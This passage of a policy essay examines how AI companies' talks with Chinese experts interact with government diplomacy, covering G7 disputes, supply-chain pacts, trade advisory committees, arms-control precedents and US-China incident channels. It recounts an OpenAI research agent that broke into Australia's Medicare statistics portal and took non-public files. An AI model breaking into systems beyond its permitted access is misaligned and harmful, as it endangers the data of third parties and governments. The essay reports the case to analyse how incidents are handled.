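Anthropic described the order as having no exception for allies. The British institute had helped look for ways round Fable's safeguards in the previous weeks, but this did not protect British users. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and hospitals. France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea were among the countries that lost access.

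The suspension weakened the allies' bargaining position, because a government that can't count on American models to find flaws in its power grid has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. At the G7 summit in Évian five days later, Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. Newsday reports that he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he also thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger.

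Several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which chosen countries or companies could use the restricted models. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes it as a possible way around the restrictions. The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme, and Clubic reports that Washington also rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

Anthropic was on the allies' side, at least on access. It publicly disagreed with the order, and Dario Amodei asked the leaders in Évian to resist the temptation to fragment. The company had customers to win back, but the episode is still evidence against assuming that a government protects its allies and that its companies undermine them.

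### The group France could not start

France wanted the G7 to create a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, worked on this for most of 2026. In May she got only an acknowledgement from the United States that the subject needed discussion, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique*.

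She tried again at ministerial meetings in September and October, and told the French Senate in early November that she had failed. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, citing Politico, says the United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its assessment. An unnamed White House official called the proposal vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

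The bureaucratic objection has some force. As 春夏冬 (2026) explains in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem, in its digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy work. France's statement after the October meeting listed a new group only as an option for coordinating them. But having four channels can also be a reason to want a coordinator, since an AI agent that broke into a bank could easily concern all of them at once.

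A Jiji Press report, *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, gives a more positive account of the October meeting, saying ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods for assessing risks. Both accounts can be true, since the United States could support closer cooperation in principle and still refuse to set up a group.

Washington had meanwhile agreed to the incident channel with Beijing. The United States has other ways to warn its allies, including intelligence links and contacts between testing institutes, so they may still hear about an incident before China does. But American and Chinese officials will now work out the definition of an incident in talks that don't include the allies. The United States went ahead without them, and no company had to take their place for that to happen.

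The best reply to the claim that company talks undermine allies is that governments bypass allies too, with much larger consequences. That doesn't excuse a company that does the same. France can complain to the White House and withhold cooperation on something else, but it has less leverage over a private company and may never learn what the company discussed. Still, anyone worried about the allies' common front in 2026 should probably look first at government policy.

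France intends to reopen the talks in December. That leaves little time before the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, which will give it a large say in what the group discusses.

### San Francisco and Shanghai

Washington has been more willing to cooperate with allies on supply chains. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI.

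The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls protecting sensitive technologies a "shared endeavor". It defines these technologies to include "knowledge" as well as goods and software, if their theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. An unpublished method for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities could plausibly fit. If it does, an American developer that shared it with a state-backed Chinese institute would be giving away something that nine other governments also want to protect.

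But the declaration has no list of controlled items like CoCom's, no procedure for approving exceptions, and no requirement that signatories consult each other before dealing with Beijing. It proposes five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI, and any practical rules would presumably have to come from there. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics fault the wider initiative for being non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and for leaving out Canada and Mexico.

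UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were also expected to sign the following week. Dutch participation matters because the country previously coordinated its controls on chip-making equipment with Washington.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with its headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference there in July 2026. Chinese officials describe the organization mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, so it may do little about safety. But it could give governments that feel shut out by Washington an alternative. Even a country that never joined could use the possibility of joining to ask the United States for better terms.

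When a reporter asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). This position is convenient for a country outside the group, but some countries friendly to the United States have a similar complaint.

A smaller Chinese initiative affects companies more directly. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capabilities. This overlaps with the testing part of France's proposal to the G7. If American developers joined the Chinese scheme and contributed methods that the allies couldn't get through the G7, China would have less need for a deal with the allies, and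 the allies would have less to trade. Publishing the benchmarks would avoid most of that problem, if they were safe to release.

### Mistral and Cohere

An ally with its own AI developer has more to offer in a negotiation. France can offer some control over Mistral AI, and Canada over Cohere. If either company produced a model as capable as the American ones, Washington and Beijing would have a reason to include its government in any agreement to slow down, because that government could otherwise let the company continue at full speed.

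A national developer also provides a fallback if Washington cuts off access again, but only a partial one, because little of the world's largest-scale computing power is outside the United States and China. Another fallback is a Chinese open-weight model. American companies are already adopting these, and Maxwell cites Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A French hospital that lost access to an American model could switch to one too, which would reduce Washington's hold over France but increase French reliance on China. Fortune (2026) described the G7 leaders as anxious in June about relying on Chinese supply chains and on American AI.

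Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sees common standards as another source of dependence. In POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, he warns that a company can become "unassailable" abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argued at the same summit that relying on a few large American groups harms allies' resilience and sovereignty. Both men have an interest in saying this because they sell alternatives to American models. Mensch's warning is still relevant to safety talks. If OpenAI and a Chinese institute drafted a test that both governments later adopted, Mistral might have to meet a standard that neither it nor France had helped write.

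Allied developers can bypass other governments too. Cohere, a Canadian company, took part in the 2023 Geneva meetings. Suppose it later had a much stronger model and taught a Chinese laboratory techniques that Washington was offering in return for inspections. The United States would then be in the position of the home state in the third row of the table, even though the company was Canadian. An American rule about who may talk to Beijing would do little to prevent this unless Canada had a similar rule.

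### Briefing several governments

Company talks don't have to hurt allies. Suppose the developer in the original example also explains its tests to the ally, whose inspectors then get better at catching cheating. If this raises the value of the deal from 18 points to 24 and the deal still needs every party, each gets 8. The rival gains too, because it can rely more on what the inspectors find in the home state.

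Companies have sometimes been closer than Washington to what the allies wanted. In Évian, Sam Altman asked for an international forum to help set standards for evaluating models, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that leaders and executives were "coalescing" around the idea. A year earlier, Britain and Canada had included a memorandum of understanding with Cohere in an agreement that also linked their safety institutes, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) note in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. The two allied governments therefore shared a relationship with a developer that didn't depend on the United States.

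Company briefings give allies weaker support than an agreement between governments, because the company decides whom to brief and what to leave out. It may concentrate on countries with large markets, and its own government can quickly take away the access that makes a briefing useful, as the June order shows. The timing of a briefing also affects an ally's bargaining power. An ally that hears about a proposed test before the Chinese side does can suggest changes or offer its own testers. A briefing given only after the two sides have settled on a method informs the ally but doesn't increase its bargaining power.

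## Ways of coordinating company talks with national negotiators

A government can ignore its developers' talks with a rival's experts, forbid them, or choose something in between. Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities, from the loosest to the tightest.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the company learns of the official position | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with officials | The company | Nothing, except what it can guess | The company strays into a live negotiation, and no official hears what it learned |
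| Notice before, report after | The company, unless officials object | Little, mainly which subjects to avoid | Nobody reads the notice, or the report omits the awkward parts |
| Technical advisers on the official delegation | The government picks the advisers and does the bargaining | A great deal, possibly including fallback offers | Industry bends the position to suit itself, or an adviser lets it slip |
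| Talks under government mandate | The government sets the subject and limits, and company staff do the talking | Its own instructions | The rival treats every engineer as an official, and the work stops when relations sour |
| Ban | The government | Only which subjects or contacts are off limits | The government loses information, and people avoid harmless contacts too |

### Telling officials or leaving them out

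The main advantage of keeping officials out of company talks altogether is that a company can't repeat a government position it has never heard. But the company also can't tell when its talks overlap with an official negotiation. Suppose its engineers help a Chinese institute draft a common form for incident reports in the same week that American officials are offering such a form in return for a reporting deadline. Beijing then gets the form without agreeing to the deadline. Officials also miss anything useful the Chinese side says at the meeting.

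A company can solve much of this with little effort by notifying officials of its meetings. Before a meeting, it would send them a page naming the participants, the place, the subjects and any documents it plans to hand over. Afterwards it would report what the other side said and asked, because questions show what people don't yet know. Americans with security clearances already have to report many of their foreign contacts, so officials would find the routine familiar.

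An official's reply to the notice can reveal what the governments are negotiating. For example, asking the company not to discuss how often inspectors should visit a data centre suggests that the two governments are bargaining over that. Officials could prevent this by giving every developer the same standing list of subjects to avoid, including some that nobody is negotiating.

Notice can also fail if no particular office has to read it, because the notices pile up and the company takes silence for approval. Since the company writes its own report, it may leave out a remark its engineer regrets making. An official could sit in on some meetings to check, but that would make those meetings Track 1.5, and the Chinese participants would probably say less.

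### Advisers who see the fallback offers

American trade negotiators have shown companies their bargaining positions since the 1970s. Businesses had complained that their role in earlier trade talks was limited and improvised, according to *International Trade* (Yager, 2009), testimony to Congress from its own auditors. Congress responded with section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974, which obliges the president to seek advice from business, labour and others on "negotiating objectives and bargaining positions" before entering into a trade agreement (U.S. Code, *Title 19—Customs Duties*). The advisory system has 26 committees and about 700 advisers, according to *Advisory Committees*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

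The U.S. Department of Commerce's *ITAC Operations Manual* (2018) lists "bargaining positions and fall-back offers" among the things officials may show advisers on the industry committees, along with estimates of each side's leverage. A fallback offer is at or near a reservation point. Each adviser must be an American citizen and hold a Secret clearance, which can take several months to get. Advisers may read classified papers only on government premises, and they may not download the confidential documents on the system's secure website.

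Under section 135, advisers may join a delegation and attend international meetings if the delegation's head agrees, but they "may not speak or negotiate for the United States". The government doesn't have to follow their advice, but it must tell them when it departs significantly from that advice. After certain agreements, the committees also report to Congress on whether the result is fair to their industry.

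People inside the system mostly think it works. Yager says negotiators, officials and committee members credited it with valuable contributions to trade agreements. In a 2002 survey sent to 720 of the 735 advisers, most respondents were satisfied with many aspects of the system, but more than a quarter thought it had not reached its potential. Many said that when strategy departed from their advice, officials told them less than half the time. By 2007, some committee chairs felt the administration took consultation seriously, while others felt it announced decisions it had already made.

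The system also favours business. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023) counted 479 advisers, of whom 84% represented business interests. Of the 16 linked to the technology sector, 14 represented corporate interests, and none came from a consumer, civil rights or union background. The group campaigns against corporate power, and its business total includes small firms and farm promotion boards, but large corporations and their trade associations alone made up 69%.

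Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal complained that corporate lobbyists filled about 80% of the seats on the industry committees, according to Vote Smart's *Senator Warren and Representative Jayapal Urge Biden Administration to Rein in Corporate*. Those committees exist to represent industry, which makes the figure less surprising. Labour has its own committee, but it didn't meet for more than two years from September 2003, partly because officials were slow to appoint members. Some people who were the only non-business member of a committee told auditors they felt isolated.

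Capture could be worse with AI because there are so few leading developers. A committee of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recommend rules that suited closed models, with no maker of open-weight models there to object. Industry advisers also represent their own firms, and the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees don't apply to them. The International Trade Administration's *ITAC 06 Charter 2026–2030* (2026), which covers the digital economy committee, keeps this arrangement. A better committee on AI would include university testers, security researchers, smaller developers and perhaps someone who runs a hospital network. Each extra member could leak the fallback offer, so officials might show the whole committee the technical questions and only a few members the terms.

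Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue between the two governments, with industry representatives in its technical subgroups. Those representatives would need stricter rules than trade advisers have. The Commerce Department's manual lets trade advisers consult colleagues in their industry about sensitive matters if they avoid specifics and ask only hypothetical questions. That may be safe when the colleague works for another American steelmaker, but it isn't safe with experts from a rival state. An adviser who has seen the government's fallback offers should therefore stay out of their company's own meetings with Chinese experts until the negotiation ends.

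Advisers would also need to consult a lawyer before discussing a slowdown with each other. According to the manual, membership does not exempt them from antitrust law.

### Chemical plants and mock inspectors

Chemical companies helped governments write the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors into civilian plants. Diplomats in Geneva needed to know whether an inspector could check a pesticide factory without exposing its trade secrets. In September 1989, Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where officials from more than sixty countries met representatives of the world's chemical industry. The industry representatives endorsed a ban and offered to keep working with the negotiators.

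Governments and companies also tested the inspections. The United States held a trial at a privately owned plant in West Virginia in 1989, and many other countries held their own. A country's own people usually acted as the inspectors, so a mistake revealed nothing to a rival. Negotiators learned from the trials which records and rooms an inspector needed to see, and the finished treaty has a detailed annex on protecting confidential information.

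The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, after American chemical makers lobbied a reluctant Senate to approve it. They had a commercial motive, since the treaty restricts its members' trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. Critics complained about the conditions Washington attached. The Senate barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Both gave other countries an excuse to claim their own exceptions.

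American drug companies took a different view when governments tried in the 1990s to add similar inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons. The main American pharmaceutical association opposed routine visits to its members' plants. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft agreement, citing risks to commercial secrets and biodefence work, and doubts that inspectors would catch cheats. The industry's opposition wasn't the only reason the plan failed.

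Most chemical makers sold no nerve gas, so inspections were the main burden a ban placed on them, and they would have lost exports if they had stayed outside the treaty. Drug companies, by contrast, expected inspections to be a nuisance with no similar benefit. AI developers would probably behave like the chemical makers on subjects such as incident definitions or protecting models from theft. A limit on the pace of development would restrict their main product, so officials should expect less impartial advice about it.

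Trial inspections would suit AI well. An American developer could let government officials act as foreign inspectors at one of its data centres and try to confirm how much computing power a training run had used. Without admitting any Chinese inspectors, the company would learn what inspectors could discover about its hardware, and the government would learn how easily a cheat could fool them. The results would need some protection, because they could also reveal how many inspections the United States really needed.

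### Los Alamos and Arzamas-16

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that thieves would take plutonium or enriched uranium from badly guarded Russian sites. The Pentagon negotiated with Russia's atomic energy ministry over better security, but the talks moved slowly, partly because Russia didn't want Americans inside its facilities.

Weapons scientists got further. In early 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, exchanged visits with their Russian counterparts. The next year, scientists from Los Alamos and from Arzamas-16, the closed city where the Soviet Union had designed its first bomb, ran physics experiments together. In 1994 the US Department of Energy authorised its laboratories to work directly with Russian institutes on guarding and counting nuclear material. The department chose the subject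 and funded the work, while the scientists on each side decided technical details such as which sensors to put on which doors.

By 2001 the programme had grown and merged with the official one. Congress's auditors reported that it had improved the protection of about a third of Russia's roughly 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material outside warheads, but complained that Russia still kept Americans out of many of the buildings. Russia ended most of the work in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the United States. The locks and detectors remained, but twenty years of cooperation among scientists had not protected the programme from a political break.

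The laboratories had advantages that an AI company lacks. Each government owned its own laboratories, the American scientists already had security clearances, and neither side was trying to win the other's customers. If Washington gave OpenAI a mandate to work with Zhipu on protecting model weights, other American developers could reasonably ask why it had chosen their competitor. A mandate would also make it hard for OpenAI's engineers to speak for themselves, because Chinese listeners would assume that Washington had approved what they said.

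Protecting model weights from criminals is a good candidate for a government mandate, since both governments want to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. But American intelligence agencies might object to making Chinese servers harder to break into. A company can't weigh that objection, and it probably wouldn't hear about it without a mandate.

### What a ban stops by accident

Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless officials certify that it carries no security risk. In 2013, NASA staff thought the ban was wider than it was and turned Chinese researchers away from an astronomy conference in California. Several astronomers announced a boycott, the congressman behind the law said it covered only bilateral meetings, and NASA reversed its decision. American engineers similarly overestimated the limits on working with Huawei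 in standards committees until the Commerce Department corrected them.

A ban on safety talks would probably have the same effect. A researcher who isn't sure whether a conference panel counts as a meeting can avoid trouble by staying home, and the government then wouldn't learn what the researcher might have heard there. Academics and non-profit groups could keep talking, but they know less about unreleased models than company engineers do.

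Chinese officials have reportedly told some of the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, which already comes close to a ban. If Washington did the same, the people who build the two countries' most advanced models would hardly meet.

Narrow bans make more sense than broad ones. A rule against sharing unpublished tests for biological weapons knowledge is easy to explain and removes little that a safety meeting needs. A ban on discussing inspection numbers during a negotiation would also do fairly little harm, as long as officials lifted it afterward.

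### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had to report an incident to a foreign government in September 2026. It went badly, although the government was a friendly one.

One of the company's internal agents, without the usual safeguards of its public models, had been researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent read patients' records. (WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the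 breach to 18 July, which looks like a slip for 18 June, the date in American time.)

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice its agent's breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September. It attributed the four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

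The warning then went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

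Even then, Australian officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had been doing. WBOI reports that they became confident only after a technical briefing from OpenAI on 22 September. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public and said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had missed the intrusion.

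### If the portal had been Chinese

If the agent had broken into a Chinese health ministry's server instead, the files might have been just as dull, but Chinese officials who found traces of an American intruder would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence. They might also have seen a pattern if the same agent had tried several government sites, as OpenAI's models did in Australia.

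A sensible sequence of calls would start in Washington:

1. OpenAI stops the agent and any similar runs, preserves the logs, and rings a duty officer in the US government within hours. It doesn't wait to finish its investigation. The officer needs to know which system the agent entered, when, what it read or changed, and whether the activity has ended.

2. The duty officer asks the defence and intelligence agencies whether anyone in government was using the agent. Beijing will want to know, and a false denial would ruin the channel's credibility.

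3. A named American official alerts a named Chinese one the same day. The message gives the times, the internet addresses from which the agent connected and the files it touched. It says that no official ordered the intrusion, and what OpenAI has done to stop a repeat.

4. Engineers from OpenAI speak to the people who run the Chinese server within a day or two, while officials from both countries listen. They explain how the agent got in and answer questions about it.

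5. The two governments and OpenAI agree on what to announce and when. Australian officials worried for days that OpenAI would publish before they were ready.

OpenAI should make an exception if the agent is still active or the damage is continuing. If a hospital's computers are failing, the company should contact the operator immediately and Washington at the same time.

Chinese technicians could compare the internet addresses and times with their own server's records, which would let them check much of the American account without seeing how OpenAI monitors its models. Records of what the agent was told to do would be stronger evidence of an accident, but OpenAI could show edited extracts and withhold the full log.

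Sharing details of the flaw itself requires more care. OpenAI told Australia how its agent had got in, which helped officials secure the server. If the flaw is only in the Chinese portal, OpenAI can describe it to the people who run the portal. If it is in software that American hospitals also use, telling a Chinese ministry first could give China's intelligence services a way into those hospitals. Chinese rules in force since 2021 already require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If the software is shared, OpenAI should tell its maker first, and the alert to Beijing could advise taking the portal offline while the maker prepares a fix.

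A direct call from OpenAI to the Chinese ministry would be quicker. But the company can't say whether American intelligence was involved, and if it called first, Washington might learn of the incident from an angry Chinese diplomat.

### What the incident channel leaves open

Much of this sequence depends on arrangements that don't exist yet. In September, each government's announcement devoted one sentence to the channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both sentences. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

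The threshold could exclude the Chinese version of the Medicare case. Stanciuc reported that the American proposal in September covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as something that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A breach of a few files of health statistics wouldn't meet that definition, and Australian officials rated the real breach as low impact. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response.

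A better threshold would also cover any event that the other government could mistake for an attack. Any unexplained intrusion into a government server would then qualify, even if the files were unimportant. This would produce more alerts, and officials who receive too many may stop reading them. The governments could send minor cases in a routine weekly message and keep the urgent line for the rest. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges anyway, to keep the channel working.

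Elmgren and Koh have reason to worry that the channel would go unused. China did not answer calls on the existing Beijing–Washington hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate military line need 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh therefore prefer civilian hosts. They suggest the State Department, supported by CAISSI, the US government's small testing centre, and the Chinese foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. This would put diplomats and technical staff at both ends. But Bessent's Treasury has led the talks so far and might want to run the channel itself.

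The governments also have to find out about incidents before they can report them. Lee and Hedlin argue in Delo that leading companies in both countries don't supply the information the channel would need. In the United States, where no federal law requires developers to report incidents, the first call in the sequence above depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator. China's government has far more power over its companies but divides responsibility for AI among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

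An accident at a Chinese developer might be even harder to learn about. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese companies may tell their regulators things they don't publish, so the review is better evidence of what outsiders can see than of what Beijing knows. Open-weight models create a separate gap because developers can't monitor copies that other people run. If a stranger's copy of a Chinese model broke into an American server, the developer and Beijing might both have no logs to share.

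Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's email to Australia led to a criminal inquiry, and a company that had entered a Chinese government server might fear for its staff in China. The US government can't promise immunity from Chinese prosecutors, but it could make prompt reporting safer at home. American aviation rules spare pilots some penalties if they report an unintentional violation within ten days. A similar rule for developers could set a 24-hour deadline for the first call and allow the full explanation to come later.

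The two governments also haven't said whether the side that receives an alert may question the company's engineers, pass the information to its intelligence services or make it public. A direct line deals only with the first message. Developers could help draft rules for what follows, because they know which facts they can establish within an hour and which take a month. If a deadline were too short, they would either report nothing or guess.

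### Dividing the subjects

The right arrangement depends on the subject, and some subjects need separate arrangements for technical work and bargaining. On verification, for example, a company can help design a tool as long as it notifies officials, but negotiators should decide the number of inspections. Military use is the clearest case for government negotiation, since only governments can determine which operations are "major" enough to need a human decision.

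| Subject | Who should handle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Companies, with notice to officials; governments for tests involving weapons knowledge | Company engineers write and run most of the tests, but a weapons test can reveal information that governments guard |
| Software flaws | Both: companies tell the software's maker, and governments handle flaws found in a rival's official systems | A repair needs technical detail quickly, but the same detail can help an attacker |
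| Incident alerts | Both: companies supply the facts and governments send the alert | Developers hold the logs, but only a government can say that it didn't order an intrusion |
| Limits on pace | Governments, with technical advice from companies and independent experts | A government can bind all its developers, and each developer has a commercial stake in the terms |
| Verification | Both: companies and universities build the tools and host trial inspections, and governments negotiate access | Engineers know how a cheat might hide a training run, but access and the number of visits are terms of the deal |
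| Military use | Governments; a company may still set conditions when it sells to its own country's forces | Armed forces answer to governments, and a company cannot promise how they will behave |
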